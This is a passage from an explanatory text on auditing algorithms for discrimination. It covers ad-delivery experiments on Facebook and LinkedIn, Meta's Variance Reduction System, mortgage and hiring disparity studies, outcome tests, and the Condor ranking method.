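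Lambrecht and Tucker also tried the obvious remedy of buying separate campaigns for men and women. The platform rejected the campaigns because aiming a job advertisement at one sex breaks US law.

### Images that people could not see

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of budget by running the same advertisement at $1 to $50 a day. The audience could be over 55 percent men with very low budgets and under 45 percent men with high ones. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's account, because an advertiser with little money will lose more of the expensive auctions to reach women. An employer can therefore reduce the share of women in its audience simply by spending less.

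The researchers then kept the budget the same and changed the content, running one advertisement about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics. Both ran at the same time and targeted the same audience. On average, over 75 percent of the people who saw the bodybuilding advertisement were men, and over 90 percent of those who saw the cosmetics advertisement were women. Competition from other advertisers and the mix of people online affected both advertisements, so these factors could not explain such a large difference.

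Most of the gender skew came from the images. Ads containing only a link to a bodybuilding or cosmetics website reached audiences that were 48 and 40 percent men, respectively. Adding text or a headline changed little, but adding the image produced nearly the full skew. In one run, Ali and colleagues swapped the two ads' images after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

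This suggested that Facebook was analysing the images itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To check, the researchers took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank square against Facebook's white background, but the file still contained the picture. The researchers ran these advertisements alongside the visible originals and five truly blank images.

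When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was about 60 percent men for the invisible "male" images and about 45 percent men for the invisible "female" ones. In a smaller audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43 and 39 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, and the invisible images skewed the audience about as much as the visible ones did. People could not have reacted differently to pictures they could not see, so this is very good evidence that software had classified the images and used the classifications to choose who saw the ads.

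#### Jobs and housing

The next experiment used realistic advertisements for eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. All the advertisements had the same budget and target audience, and all had clicks as their objective. The audience reached was over 90 percent men for the lumber jobs and up to 85 percent women for the supermarket cashier jobs.

Facebook did not report users' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They uploaded a list of North Carolina voters, whose race is on the public register, taking only white voters from one group of regions, which included Raleigh, and only Black voters from another, which included Charlotte. They could then count each impression as reaching a white or Black user according to its region. By this measure, the audience for the lumber advertisements was over 70 percent white, while the audience for the taxi driver advertisements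 was up to 75 percent Black.

With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one. The researchers addressed this in their housing experiment by running every advertisement a second time with the regions swapped, but they did not do this for the job advertisements. Audiences for the housing advertisements ranged from 51 to over 72 percent Black, and a generic advertisement that linked to Google also reached an audience near the top of that range. So an audience that is 72 percent Black does not in itself show that the content caused a skew, and the useful evidence is the difference between advertisements that ran together.

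The study, which cost a little over $8,500, showed that Facebook's system could produce large skews in who saw job and housing advertisements, even when the advertiser's targeting did not cause them. But a platform might reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks, and that it was only finding suitable applicants.

### Pairs of jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 study to answer that reply. They looked for pairs of employers that were hiring for much the same job but had very different workforces:

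| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% at jewellery shops) |

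If the system selects people only by their qualifications, it should show the Domino's and Instacart advertisements to similar audiences, but if it has learned who usually responds to each company, the Instacart advertisement should reach more women. The researchers ran both advertisements in each pair at the same time on Facebook and on LinkedIn, with neutral text and pictures and a budget of $50 per advertisement. They repeated every comparison on three separate audiences. The experiments cost close to $5,000.

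On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the predicted direction. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant skew, and the ninth showed one in the opposite direction. Nine tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so that single result is weak evidence of skew on LinkedIn.

#### One comparison in detail

Imana and colleagues published the LinkedIn counts for one of the three audiences. LinkedIn did not report the sex of the people it reached, so the researchers used men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn also hides counties with very few recipients, which left out more than 40 percent of the impressions. These are the rest:

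| Advertisement | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49.2% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54.5% |

McNemar's test does not apply here, because the auditor knows only the totals for each advertisement and not which of the two each person saw. The usual alternative is a test of the difference between two proportions. It divides the difference by its standard error, using the overall share of women, 465 out of 900 or 51.7 percent:

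Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] = 0.053 / 0.033 ≈ 1.59

The test statistic is below 1.96, the threshold at the 5 percent level, so the gap of 5.3 percentage points is not significant (p ≈ 0.11). But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 12 points. A test of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 9 points, and would often miss a smaller one. The LinkedIn results are therefore stronger evidence against a very large skew than against a moderate one, and they don't show that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral.

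The test also assumes that observations are independent, but the counts are impressions, and the same person may see an advertisement several times. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, people saw the advertisement about three times on average. If everyone in this audience had seen it three times, the real sample would be a third as large and Z would fall to about 0.9. Facebook's clearest results, those for the sales jobs, would survive the same correction, because Z was at least 11 in each trial and would stay above 6.

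#### Whether the advertiser asked for it

These advertisements used the conversion objective, so Facebook could argue that the employer had asked for likely applicants and that women were more likely to apply to Instacart. Imana and colleagues therefore ran the Facebook advertisements again with the reach objective. The gaps became smaller, but at least two of the three trials for each job still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's objective seems to increase the skew but not to be its only source.

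The design controls for qualifications only to the extent that the jobs being compared require the same ones. Delivery driver jobs probably do, but software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix may need different specialist skills, and experience of selling cars may not help much in a jewellery shop. The design also doesn't rule out a real difference in interest. Women might prefer Instacart to Domino's, and Facebook might be predicting that accurately. Imana and colleagues argue that this would not excuse the skew, because a preference for one employer is not a qualification for the job.

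### College advertisements and race

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's next study, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25 percent of the student body at US for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The for-profit sector has a record of poor job prospects and high debts for its students, and of recruiting heavily among racial minorities. The worry is that Black users will see too many ads for these colleges, whereas with the STEM job ads it was that women would see too few.

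The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and none was very selective. They spent $50 on each advertisement, ran each pair for 24 hours, and targeted 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. They repeated every comparison with the regions swapped.

With neutral pictures, the advertisement for the for-profit college reached a larger share of Black users in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The conclusions held after Holm's correction for multiple tests, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. In one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap was 7 percentage points. Each advertisement reached at least 1,500 people, so the gap was at least 3.8 standard errors.

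The gap for the same pair rose to 11 points when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own advertisements, which showed a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one. The colleges' choice of pictures and Meta's response to them both contributed to this gap.

Another set of tests shows why the researchers relied on comparisons. In these tests, they inferred race from the state, Florida or North Carolina, instead of the region. The audience for one for-profit college's advertisement was 52 percent Black in the first arrangement and 70 percent Black when they swapped the states. Location strongly affected the audience, but it affected both colleges in the pair.

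Imana and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond to a college's ad because they know the name or have relatives who went there. They reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in another state, but could not remove it. Meta might have been correctly predicting interest from such connections, which would explain the skew, but the skew would still be harmful.

### Attributing the skew to the platform

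These experiments are strong evidence that Facebook's delivery system itself produces skews. The advertiser's targeting, competition or the mix of people online could explain the skews only if they affected one of two simultaneous advertisements and not the other. The invisible images also rule out users' reactions to the pictures as the only cause.

The evidence that sex or race caused an individual decision is less direct. AdFisher changed the gender setting and kept everything else the same, but these studies changed the advertisement. They show that the ads for Domino's and Instacart jobs reached different groups, but they don't show that Facebook used a person's sex to decide who saw them. The system could have used browsing habits that differ between men and women, in which case a woman whose habits were more typical of men might have seen the Domino's ad.

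These experiments provide even less evidence about intent. A system trained to predict clicks from past behaviour could produce all of these results whether or not anyone at Facebook wanted women to see fewer jobs. Lambrecht and Tucker warn that an apparently discriminatory outcome may be weak evidence of what the advertiser or the platform intended. They add that publishing the code might not have helped, because a regulator would probably have found an algorithm for minimising costs.

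### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in housing advertisements and settled the case within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit advertisements.

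The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it:

1. It takes users who fit the advertiser's targeting and works out each group's share of all the advertising impressions they received in the past 30 days. This is the eligible ratio.
2. It works out each group's share of this advertisement's impressions, the delivery ratio.
3. It adds up the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs, and halves the total. Meta calls the result "variance", though it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics.
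4. It raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users to bring the two ratios closer together.

Suppose women in the target audience receive 55 percent of all advertising impressions but only 40 percent of the impressions of an ad for a flat. The shares for men are 45 and 60 percent. The variance is (15 + 15) / 2 = 15 percentage points, so Meta would have to move 15 percent of the ad's impressions from men to women to eliminate it.

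The settlement requires that, among advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7 percent have a variance of no more than 10 points by sex and 81 percent by race. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surname and postcode. It leaves people of unknown gender out of the calculation for sex. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines more generally how to reduce skew when such data are missing.

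Meta's *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports significant improvements in the company's own simulations and A/B tests. Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test in their 2025 study, using 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. None of the advertisements was about housing, because leaving the label off a housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. Each advertisement ran for a day on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions.

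In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 points without the system and below 10 points with it. For sex, it was usually below 5 points even without the system. These figures somewhat overstate how well the system worked, because the researchers could not see the eligible ratio. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. But the change in the audience itself does not depend on the estimate. The audience for a hair product advertisement, for example, was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent Black with it.

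When the researchers labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. Meta had said that it used the same framework for housing, job and credit advertisements, but the settlement set targets only for housing. The comparison suggests that the framework did much less where Meta applied it voluntarily, though this is weaker evidence than the main test because it used a single product and three audiences.

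Across all 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of people reached by about 10 percent and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, it made the audience more balanced but showed the advertisement to fewer people in both groups. The settlement permits this because it measures variance by impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, Meta could show an advertisement for a flat to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times, and the variance would be zero.

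Imana and colleagues then split the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. An employer could not safely copy this method, as Lambrecht and Tucker had discovered, but Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political advertisements that Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving out the largest 19 percent of advertisements, which accounted for 79 percent of impressions. They did not show that Meta had done this.

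The consultancy Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checked Meta's sampling, its estimates of race and its arithmetic. Meta paid for the review, and Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse worked from data Meta supplied and placed no advertisements of its own. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. The settlement never covered education, and the 2024 study found racial skew in college advertisements that ran after Meta had introduced the system for housing.

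## Disparities in records of real decisions

An auditor who works from records of past decisions has no control over the data, unlike one who buys advertisements and decides what they contain and whom they target. Real people chose where to apply, and a lender or an employer decided what to record about them. But records can be very good evidence that a disparity exists, because they may cover millions of decisions that had real consequences.

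It is harder to tell from records than from experiments whether race or sex caused a disparity. Randomly assigning names makes two sets of CVs alike on average, but real applicants from two groups may differ in income, debts, experience and much else. Auditors usually address this with regression, which estimates the gap that remains between people with the same values of other recorded factors, called controls. The estimate can depend heavily on which controls the auditor picks.

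### Too few controls, or too many

Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves out a factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups. Suppose a lender denies 10 percent of applicants with high credit scores and 30 percent of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants have high scores, the denial rates are:

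- White: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%
- Black: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

An auditor without the scores sees a gap of 6 percentage points that would disappear if the scores were included. Leaving them out can also make a gap look too small, if the group that the lender treats worse has better scores.

Included-variable bias arises when the auditor controls for a factor through which the discrimination occurs. Suppose another lender denies 40 percent of applicants from certain postcodes and 10 percent of everyone else, although people in both areas repay equally well. If 10 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants live in those postcodes, the denial rates are 13 and 28 percent. The lender treats everyone within an area alike, so an auditor who controls for postcode will find no gap and will miss the harm that the higher denial rate in those postcodes does to Black applicants.

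Adding a control can therefore correct one bias and introduce the other, and the data alone do not show which has happened. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. The auditor estimates each applicant's risk, compares the groups while controlling only for that estimate, and then checks how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. In the postcode example, the two areas have the same risk, so the full gap of 15 points would remain.

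The method needs a decision-maker with a clearly measurable objective. Repayment is a reasonable one for a lender, though the lender only learns whether people repay if it gives them a loan. The equivalent for a hiring manager is much less clear.

### Comparing how the decisions turned out

Another approach, which economists call an outcome test, avoids controls and looks at what happened after the decisions. If a lender demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants it approves should be safer borrowers and default less often. The test's weakness is that it compares averages, while discrimination of this kind affects the people near the lender's cut-off.

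Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have these risks of default:

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 200 |
| 5% | 300 | 400 |
| 9% | 100 | 400 |

A lender that approves everyone with a risk below 10 percent can expect 3.0 percent of borrowers in A to default and 5.8 percent of those in B. The lender would appear too generous to B under the outcome test, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

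Suppose the lender starts rejecting applicants from B whose risk is above 5 percent, and leaves the rule for A unchanged. The default rate in B falls to 22 out of 600, or 3.7 percent. This is higher than in A, so the test still suggests favouritism towards B, even though the lender has turned away 400 people it would have approved if they had belonged to A.

This is the problem of infra-marginality. Most approved borrowers are well inside the cut-off, so their risks are weak evidence of where it is. The useful comparison is between the riskiest approved borrowers, whose risk is 9 percent in A and 5 percent in B, but real records rarely identify them.

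*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) gives further reasons to distrust outcome tests for US mortgages. The government guarantees many of the loans, so a default may cost the lender little, and racial groups differ in how quickly they pay off their loans, which also affects profit. Outcome tests are also meant to detect prejudice that costs the lender money, so they can miss a lender that uses race because it predicts risk, which is still disparate treatment.

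The best-known dispute about outcomes concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

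Both can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend, so the flags are equally reliable. But the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40 percent) and 120 of the 700 in the second (17 percent). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot give both groups equally reliable flags and equal rates of both kinds of error (flagging people who do not reoffend and missing people who do).

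So ProPublica and Northpointe mostly disagreed about which measure counts. More data would not have settled that, and neither measure shows whether race caused anyone's score.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Auditors also have to choose which decisions to count together. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for two positions:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
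|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

For each position, the tool recommends Black applicants at three quarters of the rate for white applicants, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Yet in the pooled figures Black applicants do better than white applicants, because most of them applied for the position that is easier to get.

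Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within either position. If the tool had recommended 80 percent of customer service applicants and 40 percent of finance applicants in each group, the pooled rates would have been 48 percent for white applicants and 72 percent for Black applicants.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that pooling had hidden disparities at the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5.

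Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's results and found no difference large enough to attract regulators' attention. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled their records, and then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

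| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
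| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the affected positions attracted more applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The summary also says the system "discriminated", which goes further than a finding of adverse impact.

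Testing each position separately makes real disparities easier to miss because the samples are smaller. The correction for multiple tests reduces false findings but also makes real disparities harder to detect, so the true number of positions with adverse impact could be higher than the corrected counts of 82 for Black applicants and 47 for Asian applicants. Without the correction, the counts rise to 136 and 75.

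About 62 percent of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups in the analysis, and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their totals to be too low as a result. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

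The disparities for these positions are well established, but their cause is less clear. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The records contain no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of how well the models predict job performance. Applicants also came from many countries, so a racial gap for a position with international applicants may partly reflect differences between countries.

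Responsibility is also divided. The vendor built the models, but each employer chose which employees its model would imitate and decided what to do with the recommendations. Because the average position had 2,404 applications, Bommasani and colleagues think employers probably rejected most people who were not recommended, but the researchers did not see the final decisions.

#### Rejection by every employer

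The same records show that some applicants were not recommended for any position they applied to. This happened to 10 percent of the people who applied to four positions and 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than Bommasani and colleagues expected if the decision for each position had been independent, which suggests that relying on one vendor makes employers reject the same people.

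For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined the CV experiment by Kline and colleagues and found that rejections were close to independent across firms. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues had made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and every employer might reject a weak one even if each used a different vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure ability.

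The researchers did recover some of an experimenter's control, however. The models are deterministic and pymetrics had stored the game results, so they could ask the company to score a random sample of applicants for positions those people had never applied for. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person passed at least 52 of the models.

### The dispute over mortgage denials

US lenders must report their mortgage decisions to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The government publishes much of the data, including the race of applicants, but withholds credit scores to protect their privacy. This has led to a long argument over omitted variables.

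*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) described how the news organisation The Markup analysed 2.4 million mortgage applications from 2019. All were for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, to buy a home the applicant would live in. The regression had 17 variables, including race, income, loan size and two measures that had only recently become public: the applicant's debt payments relative to income, and the loan relative to the property's value. The Markup reported that, compared with similar white applicants, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times.

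These figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of denial (applicants denied divided by applicants approved) and are not quite the same as "times as likely". If lenders deny 8 percent of white applicants, the odds are 8/92, or 0.087. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.157, or a denial rate of 13.5 percent, which is 1.7 times the white rate. The gap between the two measures is small here, but it can be large when denials are common. The Markup also reported that people whose debt payments took at least half their income were 45.6 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy debts. If lenders denied 5 percent of the healthy group, an odds ratio of 45.6 would mean a denial rate of 71 percent, which is only 14 times as high.

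The lending industry objected mainly to the missing credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association said in MBA Newslink's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that regulators do not regard disparities in the public data as enough to assess fair lending. The objection was serious because, for the most comparable loans, the median credit score of white applicants was 35 points higher than that of Black applicants. Martinez replied that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has the scores, had still found higher denial rates for people of colour after controlling for credit scores.

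The Markup's estimate could also be too low. One of its 17 variables was the white share of the neighbourhood's population. If some lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods, controlling for that share would have hidden part of the discrimination, as controlling for postcode did in the earlier example.

#### What the missing variables explain

Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential data for 2018 and 2019 to study nearly 9 million applications for which the lender had used one of three automated underwriting systems. These programs, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, recommend whether to approve a loan. They are not allowed to use race or stand-ins for it, such as neighbourhood. A human underwriter at the lender makes the final decision and can overrule the recommendation.

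Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white ones. The table shows how the gaps with white applicants changed as Bhutta and colleagues added controls:

| Gap in denial rate, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Controlling for the automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also controlling for credit score, debts, income, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

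The automated recommendation accounts for just over half of the gap between Black and white applicants, and the other controls account for another quarter. The remaining 2.0 points are 22 percent of the original gap. For Asian applicants, whose average credit score was higher than that of white applicants, the gap was slightly larger with all the controls than with none.

These results are not directly comparable with The Markup's because the two studies covered different loans. Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-insured loans. As a rough comparison, a gap of 2 percentage points above a white denial rate of 8 percent corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, compared with The Markup's 1.8.

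They then asked whether unrecorded risk could explain the last 2 points. Among applicants with the same credit score, debts and other recorded factors, Black applicants were 1.5 points more likely than white ones to fail automated underwriting. Those systems cannot use race, so the difference must have come from something the researchers could not see, such as savings.

Lenders may give those hidden factors more weight than the automated systems do. To test this, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants and compared that with the lender's unexplained denials of minority applicants. The correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had almost no unexplained gap. Stricter lenders also had fewer late payments among borrowers who looked equally risky on paper, which suggests that they were screening for real risks.

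Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the remaining 2-point gap overstates the effect of disparate treatment. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo 2025), they also report that hidden risk factors explain at least part of the gap. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a strict lender overrules more automated approvals and so has more opportunities to treat groups differently. Even this small gap would represent about 13,500 denials of Black applicants over the two years if all of it were discriminatory.

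The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points at online lenders, compared with 2.0 at other lenders, even though online lenders' staff never meet the borrower. This makes face-to-face prejudice a less likely explanation, but it does not show what the online lenders were doing differently.

Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders treat people with the same risk factors differently because of race, and their controls suit that question. They did not examine disparate impact. If an automated system relied on something that hurt Black applicants but did not predict default, controlling for its recommendation would hide the harm. Bhutta and colleagues also point out that low credit scores may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as by employers. On differential treatment by race, their study is much stronger evidence than The Markup's because it includes the variables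 that lenders used.

### Separating direct influence from influence through other features

Rankings are harder to analyse than approvals because one person's place depends on everyone else's. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, Condor, for an auditor who has a finished ranking and data about the people in it but cannot query the system that produced it.

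Call the protected attributes Z, the features relevant to the task X, and the ranking R. The method uses two tests. The unconditional test asks whether Z and R are associated at all. The conditional test, which is the new part, asks whether they are still associated among people with the same X. It works like this:

1. For every pair of people, calculate how similar they are in X, in Z and in rank.
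2. Remove whatever the similarities in X can predict from the similarities in Z and in rank.
3. Measure the association between what is left, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Keep X and the ranking fixed, and give everyone new protected attributes drawn from a model that predicts Z from X alone. Recalculate the score, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of these artificial scores that are at least as high as the real one.

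The two results together give a diagnosis:

| | No association once X is fixed | Association remains once X is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **No association overall** | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| **Association overall** | Influence through the features | Direct influence |

If women rank lower only because fewer of them have a certain degree, the result should be "influence through the features". If they rank lower than men with the same degree and experience, it should be "direct influence".

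#### The assumptions

Ferrara and colleagues assume that X affects the ranking, that the ranking does not affect X, and that nothing else in the analysis causes Z. The last two assumptions are usually reasonable for race and sex. But they also assume that the ranking system had no information beyond X and Z, which is much harder to guarantee. Condor is therefore open to omitted-variable bias. An auditor who ran it on mortgage records without credit scores could find "direct influence" that was really the influence of the scores. Condor is also open to included-variable bias, because if X includes a feature that carries discrimination, such as postcode, the method may attribute the harm to a legitimate difference.

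The "causally impossible" result can also occur when two effects cancel out. In the pooling example, Black applicants were at a disadvantage for each position but applied more often for the easier one. With slightly different numbers, the pooled rates would have been equal, and an auditor who treated the position as part of X would have found an association only after fixing X. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis that includes the Condor paper, describes nearly the same case, in which a ranking looks fair on average but places members of one group below others with identical features. An auditor who gets this result should investigate it instead of dismissing it.

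The method can also miss real effects. Ferrara and colleagues built rankings from COMPAS data by mixing a score based on X with a score based on race or sex. When the protected attributes had less than half the weight, Condor generally reported that they had no influence, even though they were part of the score. A weight of 40 percent may have changed the order only slightly, but the result shows that "no influence" can mean "too little to detect". When they replaced the protected attributes with random noise, Condor raised no false alarms, while two of the three rival methods did.

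#### Why direct influence is not intent

For their final test, Ferrara and colleagues applied Condor to five public datasets without adding any bias. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in Adult, a dataset of people's work and demographic details. The "ranking" in Adult was the dataset's record of who had a high income. No single employer or program had put these people in order, so the result could not reveal a ranker's intentions.

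Even where a company did produce the ranking, "direct" only means that the listed features do not account for the association. A model might have learned the pattern from past decisions without its developers noticing, or used a feature that the auditor did not know about. "Influence through the features" does not rule out intent either, because someone who wanted to exclude a group could choose a feature for that purpose, much as American Airlines could favour its own flights in SABRE by choosing criteria that matched them.

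## Why the same disparity can be intended or unintended

People arguing about whether a disparity was intended often confuse how a system produced it with what anyone knew or wanted. A bank can openly use sex in a formula without wishing anyone harm, and a bank that wants to exclude Black applicants can do so with a formula that doesn't include race.

### How a gap arises and what people knew

The mechanism is the route by which a gap gets into the outputs. State of mind concerns the people involved, and four levels cover most cases:

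- **Purpose:** someone wants the disparity.
- **Knowing acceptance:** someone knows about it, does not want it for its own sake, and goes ahead anyway.
- **Carelessness:** someone had good reason to check for it and did not.
- **Ignorance:** nobody knew, and nobody had much reason to suspect.

Each of the common mechanisms can occur on purpose or unnoticed:

| Mechanism | On purpose | Unnoticed |
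|---|---|---|
| Explicit use of the attribute | A lender sets a higher bar for one race | A developer feeds every column of a database into a model, including sex |
| Proxy picked by people | A manager refuses certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers | A manager prefers staff who live nearby, to reduce lateness |
| Proxy learned from data | A developer sees what the model has learned and keeps it for that reason | Nobody looks |
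| Biased label | A firm trains on a prejudiced supervisor's ratings because they favour men | The firm takes the ratings at face value |
| Missing data | A firm leaves out branches with mostly Black customers, so that the model serves them badly | The data come from people who own smartphones |
| Engagement objective | An employer pays for clicks, knowing that this will keep women from seeing the job | A platform uses the same objective for every advertisement |

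The smartphone case involves a real app, Street Bump, which used the motion sensors in Boston residents' phones to detect potholes. Barocas recounts this example, which is Kate Crawford's, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*. Fewer people in poorer areas had smartphones, so a city that relied on the app would have repaired fewer roads there. Barocas contrasts this with a scenario from the conference organiser Alistair Croll, in which a firm guesses customers' race from the music they like and then denies them loans. Both practices could harm the same people equally, but only the firm in Croll's scenario intends the harm.

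Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that discrimination by data mining is "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of how people use an algorithm, meaning that it arises from data, objectives or user behaviour without anyone having sought it. But they also describe "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker uses one of these same mechanisms as cover. The decision-maker could make deliberate discrimination look accidental by collecting skewed data, or by insisting that biased past decisions are a fair set of examples to learn from.

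Some combinations of intent and knowledge are impossible. For example, nobody can choose a postcode for its racial make-up without knowing what that is. But a disparity can become intentional without any change to the system. A model might learn a proxy that nobody notices, and an executive might later discover it and keep it because of whom it excludes.

Explicit use of race or sex does not reliably indicate motive either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a college that requires letters from applicants' teachers, some of whom are racially biased. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that students from one group do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it.

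A model may also learn to distinguish groups because its developers tried to make it fair. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks on tasks such as detecting a smile, with a penalty for selecting one group more often than another. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from each network's final layer. Accuracy tended to rise with the penalty in 71 of 72 combinations of task and attribute, and 62 of these correlations were statistically significant. In one case, the classifier recovered sex with 98 percent accuracy. The networks did not receive the attribute as an input when making decisions, but they had learned to recognise it, which let them even out selection rates by treating the groups differently. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is disparate treatment and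 probably unlawful in many US settings, yet the developer would have been trying to remove a gap.

### One lending rule with three histories

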